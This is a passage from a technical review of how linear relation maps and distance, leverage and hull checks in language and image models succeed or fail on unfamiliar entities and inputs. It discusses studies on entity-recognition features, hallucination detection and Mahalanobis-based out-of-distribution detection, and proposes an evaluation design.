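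These figures are slightly optimistic, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and the constant on the same entities they used for scoring. Some also overstate how well the map works. OLMo answers "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, and the map counts as faithful when it gives the same word. Two relations about the years in which presidents were born or elected at first had perfect faithfulness only because the map and the model both produced a blank space before the number. The scores were 0.74 and 0.79 after this was corrected.

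A map seems to work well when the model readily associates the answer with the entity. Rohweder and colleagues measured this by the rank of the model's answer in a linear readout of the entity's representation for the prompt "X is known for", which doesn't mention the relation. Across the 28 relations, this rank correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In free text, OLMo mentioned the right country for 96% of cities, but the right mother for only 10% of people. This helps explain why the map to chief executives fails even for ordinary companies, an error that no distance check can detect.

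Faithfulness also differs from truth, because a relation map can be right when it disagrees with its model. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the sentence a third time. GPT-J gave the true answer to 2% of 11,891 such prompts. Relation maps applied to the last mention of the entity gave the true answer 54% of the time.

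### Which entities are inside the data support?

For a map built from tangents, plain distance has a better theoretical basis than leverage. Let M be the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes per unit of distance. The error of the tangent at xᵢ is then at most ½M‖x − xᵢ‖², so the error of the averaged map, before anyone multiplies W by a constant, is at most

½M(‖x − x̄‖² + v)

where x̄ is the mean of the eight entities and v is their average squared distance from it. It doesn't matter in which directions the eight entities vary, because their variation played no part in estimating W. This is only an upper limit, and nobody knows M for a language model. If we fit the map by regression instead, leverage regains its meaning as the variance of the prediction.

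A map may also work for entities quite unlike those in its reference set. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the entities of every other relation. Three of the relations link occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to the gender people associate with them. Each of these three maps was right about 65% of the time on the entities of all three relations, and the map for occupations did better on characteristics than the map for characteristics did. They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as gender or country, rather than specific relations.

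A distance score would probably raise false alarms in such cases. Representations tend to group by kind, so most personal characteristics would look remote from a reference set of occupations. The tolerance has limits, however. When Christ and colleagues trained a small network to produce maps for relations it had not seen, it succeeded only when a map from its training data would have done nearly as well. The exception was arithmetic, where relations such as "plus 6" follow a regular pattern and the new maps were right 96% of the time.

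Ravfogel and colleagues propose an explanation for why a map can work on new entities. They suggest that an entity's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes, one per relation, and that later parts of the network select the attribute that answers the prompt. They trained a small transformer on random facts, froze it, and replaced the facts with new ones by changing only the entities' vectors. The frozen network recalled many of the new facts. On this account, a map works on an entity if the entity's vector encodes the answer in the usual way, whether or not the entity has close neighbors in the reference set.

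The theory also predicts errors that no check on x could detect. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same entity, as if the network had returned a person's birthplace when asked for an occupation. With the same reference set, the leverage of x is the same for both questions.

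They then looked for the same linear structure in five pretrained models and five kinds of entity. For each relation, they trained an affine probe on 80% of the entities and tested it on the rest. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. At the best layer, the score averaged 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies, 0.56 for buildings, 0.55 for programming languages and 0.44 for films. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia, the probes put the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

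These results show that the probes work for new entities, but not that they extrapolate, because a random fifth of the people in a data set will mostly resemble the other four fifths.

### Leaving out whole places and periods

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the harder kind of test for periods as well as places. The table gives the average proximity error for Llama-2-70b; random guessing would give 0.5.

| Group left out | Error with the group in the fitting data | Error without it |
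|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Century (deaths of historical figures) | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Decade (songs, films and books) | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Year (news headlines) | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Omitting a period did much less damage than omitting a place. Most periods fall between two others, and writing about one century or decade presumably resembles writing about the next.

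Omitting a type of work was much worse than omitting a decade. When the fitting data left out one type, such as books or films, the error on that type averaged 0.271, compared with 0.159 when the data included it. The probe still put the works in roughly the right order, so Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the predicted dates shifted generally because the types are not spread evenly over time. In the terms of the relation map, W still worked but b was wrong. A few dated examples of the missing type would be enough to correct such a shift.

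Barenholtz helps explain why countries matter so much by comparing language models with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together. The language models were better mostly at assigning places to the right country, and no representation ordered places well within a country. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles predicted coordinates as well as Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. This fits the mechanism Gurnee and Tegmark described, in which a probe relies on country membership rather than a map of the world.

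### Frequency in the training text

How often a fact occurs in the network's training text may matter more than the reference set. For 24 relations, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the entity and the answer appear in the same stretch of training text. They compared these counts with causality, a measure of map quality. Causality is how often the model gives the intended answer after researchers use the map in reverse to edit x.

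Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the entity (0.66) or the answer (0.59). In OLMo-7B, average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose entities and answers co-occurred more than about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B, and it was the same early and late in training in the OLMo models.

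Below the threshold, a model may answer correctly even though no linear map captures the facts well. Stars and their constellations co-occur about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B gives the correct constellation for a star 84% of the time when the prompt includes examples, but the causality of the linear map is only 44%.

Rohweder and colleagues found weaker correlations in OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with co-occurrence, 0.57 with answer frequency and only 0.14 with entity frequency. The two studies used different quality measures and counting methods, so the gap between their results is hard to interpret. Both also compare whole relations, so they suggest that maps are better for relations about common things but don't show that a map makes more mistakes on the rarer entities within a relation.

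The most direct evidence on that point comes from 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo-3-7B names both cities correctly for all 22, but the map for capitals was right for only 12. It was right for 7 of the 9 countries in the original data set and 5 of the 13 others, which Rohweder and colleagues describe as rarer in text. Wrong answers included the country's own name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, and Paris for Morocco and Ivory Coast. Computing b from 500 other random sets of eight countries gave totals between 10 and 14, so an unlucky choice of examples probably doesn't explain the errors.

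With so few countries, a difference as large as 7 of 9 against 5 of 13 would arise by chance about one time in ten. If the pattern is real, a check on x could be most useful in cases like this. The model's knowledge was not at fault, so a sign that the model doesn't recognize the entity would not have warned of the errors. It is unknown whether the countries that failed have unusual representations.

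### Features for known and unknown entities

Language models seem to represent whether they recognize a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models about the attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore describe the model's answers, not its training text. A real city is labeled unknown if the model gets every attribute wrong, and an obscure one can be labeled known after two lucky guesses.

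They then used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the representation of each name's last token. For each feature, they compared the share of known entities on which it was active with the share of unknown ones. To find the most general features, they ranked them by their smallest difference across the four types of entity. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown entities were active more often and those for known entities less often, as expected.

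Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features' effects by adding each feature's direction to the representations of the name and of the prompt's closing tokens. The chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model normally declines some questions about unknown entities, but with the "unknown" direction added, it declined nearly all of them. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often, and in one case it invented facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The "unknown" direction also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which helps explain why they failed to retrieve any facts. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

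The added vectors were about twice as long as the representation, so the altered representations were probably far from anything the model normally produces. The reverse experiment provides stronger evidence. Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no part of it could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals became much less common. This suggests that the model normally uses the direction.

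A different feature predicts errors directly. Among questions that a first-generation Gemma chat model did answer, this feature's activity just before the answer separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The feature is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

Later work has found similar features. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some sparse features to answers that substitute one entity for another, and others to answers with altered numbers. This supports the idea that particular errors are associated with particular features, but the paper did not retest the features for known and unknown entities.

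### Why a distance score can miss an unknown name

Leverage measures how rare a pattern is in the reference set, so it flags unfamiliar entities only when they are rare there. Suppose that a feature equals 1 for every city unfamiliar to the model and 0 for every familiar one. In a regression on this feature and a constant, a city's leverage is 1 divided by the number of reference cities with the same value. If 50 of 1,000 reference cities are unfamiliar, each of them has a leverage of 0.02 and each familiar city has about 0.001, so leverage separates the two groups perfectly. With 500 of each, every city has a leverage of 0.002, and leverage can't separate them. With 950 unfamiliar cities, the familiar ones have the higher leverage and are flagged instead. Someone with labels for which cities are unfamiliar could use the feature itself to tell the groups apart in all three cases.

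One reason to limit the reference set to entities the model answers correctly is that a feature for unknown names then hardly varies, so ridge leverage with a small penalty gives it a large weight. But a representation has thousands of other directions, and ordinary variation along them can hide a shift along this one.

An unknown name could even have unusually low leverage. If the vector of a known city contains a component for its country, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' theory, the vector of an invented city may contain a weak mixture of several countries. A mixture of all the countries in the reference set is close to the mean and so has low leverage. City S in the six-point example is such a case, because it lies halfway between the two countries. This is a conjecture, because it depends on where invented names lie in a given model.

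A name's representation can also lie near those of real entities of the wrong kind. Researchers read the representation at the name's last token, and "Wilson Brown" shares that token with many real people. Rohweder and colleagues give the example of Rolf Thommessen, listed as an actor in their data. The most prominent association in OLMo's representation of his name is whistleblowing, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work in that area. For the star rho01 Cnc, the leading associations are with machining, where CNC stands for computerized numerical control. If the reference set includes law firms and manufacturers, the diagnostics may flag neither name.

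### Scores for hallucinated details

Research on hallucination, in which language models invent facts, addresses a related question but mostly uses other scores. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) collected 157 short biographies written by ChatGPT and labeled 18,785 words and phrases in them as true or false, of which about 15% were false. They tested five scores, all based on the probabilities that a second language model assigns to the text.

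With Llama 3 8B as the second model, the plain probability of each phrase detected false phrases with an AUROC of 0.57. The best score, Focus, reached 0.78. It counts only keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries forward uncertainty from earlier words that the model attends to. The choice of score mattered more than the choice among 17 language models. Yeh and colleagues mention detectors that estimate how likely a text is under the training distribution, a family that includes Mahalanobis distance, but they tested only scores that apply to single tokens.

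Leverage would not fit this task well. One biography correctly gives a man's date of birth as March 9, 1941, but wrongly says that he was born in Ramos Mejia. Both claims are about the same man, so a score computed from his representation would not distinguish them. Computing the score from the representation of Ramos Mejia would not obviously help either, because the town is real and the mistake is in connecting it to this man.

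### A proposed test

A direct test of the diagnostics would fit a relation map with whole groups of entities left out, then measure how well each score predicts wrong answers. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

OLMo is a suitable model because its training text is public, so one can count how often each entity occurs. For closed models, Merullo and colleagues can estimate the frequency of an answer to within a factor of ten about two-thirds of the time. But their estimate uses the quality of relation maps, so it can't serve as an independent control in a study of why those maps fail.

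The held-out groups should be of two kinds. If the relation is from cities to countries and every city in Kenya is held out, the answer "Kenya" is also missing from the fitting data, so the map has to produce a country it was never fitted to produce. If the relation is from people to their native languages and everyone from one century is held out, only the people are new, and the answers are familiar. A diagnostic might work for one kind of extrapolation and not the other. A set of invented names would show how often each score flags a name that has no right answer.

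A few thousand entities would be enough to fit the map by ridge regression, and a second map built from tangents would show whether the results depend on the method. The test should compare ridge leverage, distance to the nearest reference entity, class-wise Mahalanobis distance and hull membership. Hull membership should be computed in a few principal components, because nearly every entity is outside the hull in the full space. The comparison should also include the features for known and unknown entities, the map's confidence in its answer and the model's confidence in its own answer. Researchers would have to choose the layer, the ridge penalty and any thresholds on groups that they don't use for the final test.

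An evaluation should also record separately whether the map is right, whether the model is right, and whether the two agree. In the example of the 22 countries, the model was always right and the map often wrong. Scoring should use complete answers, so that "University" alone doesn't count as a success, and should exclude names that the model takes to mean someone or something else.

Frequency can make a useless score look good. Suppose the map gets 10 of 100 common cities wrong and 50 of 100 rare ones. A score of 1 for every rare city and 0 for every common one has an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting wrong answers, although it only reflects how common the city is. If we compare wrong answers only with right answers for cities of similar frequency, the AUROC drops to 0.5. Leverage might have the same problem if rare names tend to lie far from the reference set. The proposed test would therefore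 compute the AUROC within narrow bands of frequency and average the results.

The number of groups matters more than the number of entities. If the map fails for Nairobi because its training data included no Kenyan cities, it will probably fail for Mombasa too. With 1,000 test cities from 20 countries absent from the training data, and a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same country, the test set provides about as much information as 64 independent cities. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole countries.

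A diagnostic would pass if higher scores were associated with more wrong answers among entities of similar frequency within the missing groups. It should also improve error predictions based on the map's and the model's confidence, which take almost no compute to obtain. If the map got 60% of the Kenyan cities right and leverage flagged them all equally, leverage would have detected that the cities came from a missing group, but it wouldn't have helped identify which answers were wrong.

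## Which failures do distance and hull checks miss?

Distance and hull checks use only a new entity's position, so they can't detect an error at a position that looks ordinary. The relation may bend where the reference set has a gap, or the network may not represent what makes the entity unusual. An entity can also differ clearly from the reference set in one direction without being unusually far from it overall.

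### Errors inside the data

In the six-point example, let the answer equal x₁ + x₂ at all six reference entities. Regression then finds the map y = x₁ + x₂, which fits perfectly. But suppose the true answer is 10 wherever x₁ + x₂ is strictly between −3 and 3. No reference entity lies in that strip, so the fit doesn't reveal that the map is wrong there.

| New entity | Map's answer | True answer | Leverage | Inside the hull |
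|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, in the middle | 0 | 10 | 0.17 | Yes |
| R, at the edge | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.45 | No |
| Q, beyond the end | 8 | 8 | 0.76 | No |
| P, off the band | 0 | 10 | 4.17 | No |

The map is wrong by 10 at both S and P, although S has the lowest possible leverage and P has 25 times as much. The hull check accepts S but flags Q and R, where the map is correct. Leverage detects wrong answers among these four entities no better than chance (AUROC 0.5).

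Leverage misses the error at S because it measures variance and not bias. Write the true answer as x'β + g(x), where g is the departure from a linear relation. If the noise in the reference answers has variance σ², the expected squared error of the prediction is

σ²h(x) + (g(x) − Σ cᵢg(xᵢ))²

where cᵢ is the weight of reference answer i in the prediction. The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Here g is zero at every reference entity, so the bias at S is the full 10. Statisticians usually estimate σ² from the residuals, which are all zero in this case, so the calculated standard error would be zero everywhere, even at P.

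More data of the same kind doesn't reduce the error at P. With a thousand copies of each reference entity, P's leverage falls from 4.17 to 0.004 and its squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 20 to 24, but the error stays at 10. Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from having limited data, because it vanishes as ordinary data accumulate even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to a network's features for airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grew.

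Class-wise distance and the Christoffel function can detect the gap around S, but they would flag S just as strongly if the true answer there were 0 and the map were right. Only the true answer can show whether the map is wrong at S. If someone looks it up and adds S to the reference set, the refitted map returns 1.43 at S, but the true answer is 10. The residual of 8.57 is six times as large as any other, which is strong evidence against a linear relation.

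Checking against known answers is also the only way to detect a change in the relation itself, as when Juba became a city in South Sudan. If the answer has changed for 5% of entities and the map still returns the old ones, checking 59 randomly chosen entities against a current source gives a 95% chance of finding at least one change. If only 0.1% of answers have changed, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks, so random checks are a poor way to find isolated changes.

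### Differences that the features don't record

Li and colleagues' classifier for airplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much like cats, so Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A better distance measure would not have helped, because no detector can separate inputs from their representations if the network represents them identically.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters in larger networks by training what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ordinary and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. They tested it on four ImageNet networks and three collections of unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder collections from ordinary images. Li and colleagues treat the difference between its AUROC and 1 as an error that no feature-based detector can avoid. On their hardest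 test, this error was above 5% for a very large version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network pretrained on internet-scale data.

This somewhat overstates the limit. The oracle is a reasonable estimate of what the features contain, but it isn't a strict bound because it is linear. Suppose the unfamiliar entities in the six-point example are P, at (2, −2), and its mirror image at (−2, 2). No linear score can have an AUROC above 0.5, because raising the score of one lowers the score of the other by the same amount. Yet leverage separates both from the reference set perfectly.

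Distance checks may also miss changes in brain recordings that the classifier's features don't capture. When Bomatter and Gouk removed all frequencies above 30 Hz, Mahalanobis distance detected the change at close to chance level, with an AUROC of 0.51 on both of their data sets, possibly because the classifier makes little use of high frequencies and its features hardly changed. Their generative detector, SITN, works on the raw recordings and detected a stronger version of this filtering almost perfectly.

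Features are especially likely to disappear when all the training data are of one kind. A network that classifies tissue slides never needs to represent that its input is a tissue slide, because every training image is one. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) divides the input into features that determine the class and independent features that identify the domain, such as medical imaging. It proves that the most compressed representation that still determines the class contains no information about the domain. Real training may not compress that far, but with models trained on medical images, detectors had a false positive rate of 53% on handwritten digits, on a measure where guessing would give 95%.

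The same group's 2026 theorem is about distances. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, split each feature vector into two parts. One lies in the class subspace, which consists of the directions that separate the class averages, and the other lies outside it. Let ε be the difference between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs within the subspace, and let τ² limit the average squared length of the outside part for both. Their argument then implies that the nearest-neighbor distances of the two groups differ on average by no more than about

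ε + 4τ

If both quantities are small, a nearest-neighbor detector can hardly distinguish the groups.

The published theorem gives a bound of 4τ², which is too strong and should be 4τ. Suppose ordinary vectors have no outside part and unfamiliar ones have an outside part of length 0.1. Their nearest-neighbor distances can then differ by 0.1, but with τ = 0.1 the published bound is only 0.04. The proof has a term proportional to τ in its first step and replaces it with τ² at the end without justification. Correcting the bound doesn't change the theorem's qualitative conclusion.

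The case against Mahalanobis distance is weaker. It divides by the variance in each direction, so it can magnify a small outside part. A ridge penalty λ limits that part's contribution to its squared length divided by λ. Yang and colleagues conclude that Mahalanobis distance fails as well, but this follows only if the outside part is small compared with λ for unfamiliar inputs too. In their measurements, unfamiliar images usually had a larger outside part than ordinary ones. Mahalanobis distance also had a false positive rate of 26%, compared with 53% for the energy score.

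The remedy uses DINOv2 as a teacher. It removes from the teacher's features the directions that separate the classes, then trains the narrow network to predict what is left while it learns its usual task. The table shows the share of ordinary images that Mahalanobis distance wrongly flags with each network's features when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Each figure is an average over eight narrow image collections.

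| Features | Images from another domain | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained with the teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| The teacher's own features | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The teacher's features detect images from another domain almost perfectly but are of little use for detecting new classes from the same domain. In their 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues proposed checking a general network's features first and then the narrow network's. That would handle images from another domain but leave the problem of new classes largely unsolved.

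A relation map fitted to a general language model should have less of this problem, because the model's training text covers many domains. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may bring the problem back. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on narrow image collections, its features varied in fewer directions and detection tended to get worse.

### One large shift among thousands of features

A distance score may miss an unfamiliar entity even when the network's features clearly distinguish it from ordinary ones. With 4,096 independent, normally distributed features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary entity averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. Shifting an entity by 10 standard deviations in one feature raises that average by only 100. The AUROC is then about 0.78, and a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary entities catches about 30% of the shifted ones. Someone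 who knew which feature had shifted could separate the groups almost perfectly using that feature alone. If the distance used only 32 features, including the shifted one, its standard deviation would be 8 and the same shift would be obvious.

Li and colleagues estimated how much this dilution lowers AUROC for the four ImageNet networks. They computed the principal components of the ordinary and unfamiliar images together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the avoidable gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

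The choice of components doesn't transfer to other kinds of unfamiliar image. For one of the transformers, the 32 components that helped detect one collection of images made detection worse on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM also try to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions, but they use only ordinary data to identify them. Neither did as well as standard Mahalanobis distance with the best components.

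Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar problem independently and gives a mathematical account of it. Suppose that unfamiliar inputs have the same covariance Σ as ordinary ones but a mean that differs by Δ. For normally distributed features, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance then depends on Δ only through

√(Δ'Σ⁻¹Δ)

Mahalanobis distance measures the length of a shift in units of the data's spread, so shifts of equal length on this scale get the same score whatever their direction. A classifier trained on both ordinary and shifted examples can put all its weight on the direction that separates them, but a detector fitted only to ordinary data has no way to identify that direction.

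In one of Balachandran's tests, the unfamiliar texts were newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, a topic left out of training. A linear classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar texts had an AUROC of 0.91, whereas the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbors reached only 0.57. The network's representations therefore contained the difference, unlike those of the network that confused dogs with cats. Dilution was severe in this case, but for most other unfamiliar classes that resembled the training data, the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10.

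There is no general rule for which directions to keep. Balachandran measured the shift's direction in four of the settings tested, and 86% to 94% of the shift was in the 10% of directions with the most variance. Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the least weight. Evening out the weights by moving the covariance matrix toward the identity matrix improved the AUROC in most settings, by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in an ImageNet network. But *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* reports the opposite for one vision transformer, where detection worked best with mostly low-variance directions.

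But evening out the weights can hide points like P that break a correlation, because it has the same effect as a large ridge penalty.

### Unfamiliar inputs that move toward the center

Some unfamiliar inputs end up closer to the center of the data than ordinary ones. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied how this happens with rotated digits and photographs with added noise. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix that responds mainly to the directions training inputs occupy. Part of an unfamiliar vector lies in other directions, so the product is shorter. The effect strengthens over successive layers, until the output depends mostly on the constants each layer adds.

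Those constants tend to produce roughly the best single answer for the training data, such as the average label. Kang and colleagues found that predictions moved toward this answer as inputs became less like the training data, across eight data sets including image and text data.

For example, suppose P's vector shrinks to a quarter of its length, from (2, −2) to (0.5, −0.5). Its squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 20 to 1.25, below the 1.67 of every reference entity. The hull check also accepts P, because it is now halfway between the reference entities at (2, 1) and (−1, −2).

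The mean of the data is zero in this example. Many networks replace negative features with zero, which makes the mean positive, but a vector of zeros can still look ordinary. If each of k independent features is a standard normal variable with its negative values replaced by zero, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean averages k for ordinary inputs and is 0.47k for a vector of zeros.

Later work shows exceptions to this pattern. Müller and Hein note that unfamiliar inputs don't always have shorter feature vectors than ordinary ones. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) contrasts Kang and colleagues' result with the theoretical result that fully connected networks with a common activation function extrapolate in straight lines. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers can produce outputs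 that diverge. It adds that a constant answer may be more dangerous than a diverging one, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion.

As x shrinks toward zero, a relation map's output Wx + b approaches b, so the map returns the same country for every affected name. A country that appears far more often than expected is a warning sign, but its frequency doesn't show which of those answers are wrong.

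Dividing each vector by its length can undo the shrinkage, because the shortened P still points in the same direction. Müller and Hein tested this on 17 kinds of simple artificial image, such as noise. They counted a test as failed if the false positive rate was at least 10%. Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests with three networks, and dividing by length reduced all three counts to zero.

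*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* considers a more flexible form of normalization, which divides each feature vector by a power of its length. The best power varied greatly between networks and data sets. Choosing the power from ordinary data alone often gave better results than using either the original or the fully normalized features.

A check can also flag unusually small distances. With 512 normally distributed features, the squared distance of an ordinary input is nearly always between 400 and 620, so a value close to zero is as suspicious as a very large one. This works less well for real feature vectors, because their lengths can vary much more than a normal distribution implies.

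Kang and colleagues found that adversarial inputs could be an exception to the usual pattern. In general, there is no guarantee that a score fitted on ordinary inputs will catch inputs chosen to evade it.

### Distant entities with correct answers

Q and R are false alarms for the hull check, because the relation continues beyond the reference set. Such cases are common because engineers build networks to give the same answer when irrelevant aspects of an input change, such as the hospital where a scan was made. Li and colleagues argue that in many applications, handling such inputs correctly would be better than flagging them. The two aims can conflict. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a large set of unusual images, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

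False alarms can also be more common for some kinds of ordinary input than others. Müller and Hein set a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary ImageNet images, and the flagged images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes. If every image had the same chance of being flagged, we would expect about 900 classes. Normalization raised the number to 728, which is still well below 900, so false alarms remained concentrated in some classes. Similarly, a check on a relation map could wrongly flag cities in some countries more often than in others.

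Adding examples from the distant group to the reference set is the obvious way to reduce false alarms, but it makes the group look ordinary whether or not the map's outputs are right there. In the guard-model tests, 20 Swahili conversations were enough to remove most of the false alarms on Swahili text.

Balachandran discovered by accident that detectors can miss a group of documents that is in both the network's training data and the detector's reference set. The benchmark treated office memos as unfamiliar, but both sets contained them. One detector measured how a document's representation changed when parts of the network were switched off. Its AUROC on memos was 0.326, so it usually rated them as more ordinary than the ordinary documents. After Balachandran removed the memos from both sets and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on the representation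 itself rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

In further tests on four image networks, Balachandran changed only the reference set, removing the supposedly unfamiliar classes from it. The AUROC of the better of two standard detectors rose from between 0.25 and 0.78 to between 0.81 and 1.00. For a relation map, it therefore makes sense to check the answers for a sample of distant entities before adding that group to the reference set.

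### Does the same probe work in a new domain?

Distance scores can't show whether a relation still holds in a new domain, because they don't use any answers from that domain. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, compare two probes instead of two sets of points. Their probes answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. Let u be the weights of a probe trained in the original domain, v the weights of one trained in the new domain, and Σ the covariance of the features in the new domain. The similarity is

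u'Σv / √(u'Σu × v'Σv)

This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the new data. It is 1 if they agree perfectly, up to a change of scale, and −1 if they always move in opposite directions.

Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance because a small step can be unusual in a direction with little variation. A probe's weight on such a direction hardly affects its output, so comparing weights requires the covariance itself. In the six-point example, a probe that uses only x₁ and one that uses only x₂ have perpendicular weight vectors, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. But the two features rise and fall together along the band, so the covariance-weighted similarity is 0.93.

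Suppose the features have the same distribution in both domains, but every "yes" in the original domain becomes a "no" in the new one. No distance score or hull check would detect the change, but the similarity between the two probes would fall from 1 to −1.

Ying and colleagues tested how well the similarity predicts transfer on 24 data sets covering truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They measured transfer by the original probe's AUROC on the new task, where 0.5 means the probe's output no longer separates "yes" from "no". A straight line fitted to the similarity explained at least 93% of the variation in this AUROC in every setting across three language models and several layers. Ordinary cosine similarity explained as little as 6%.

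They also explain why the relationship is nearly straight. Let s be the gap between the original probe's average outputs for "yes" and "no" in the new domain, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the outputs are normally distributed, the two groups are equally common and the best probe separates them well, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2), similarity ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. When s is 0, the AUROC is 0.5 and the similarity is 0. When s is 1, they are 0.76 and 0.45, and when s is 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both curves flatten as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

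The relationship weakens when one answer is much more common than the other, or when the new probe is the difference between the average "yes" and the average "no". Ying and colleagues tested only questions with two possible answers, so the method would need extending for a relation whose answer could be any of 200 countries.

The method also needs labeled examples from the new domain to train the second probe. Anyone who has those labels can measure the original probe's errors directly, so the similarity is more useful for explaining why a probe transfers than for predicting when it will fail to. Ying and colleagues suggest that training probes without labels might remove this requirement, but leave that to future work.
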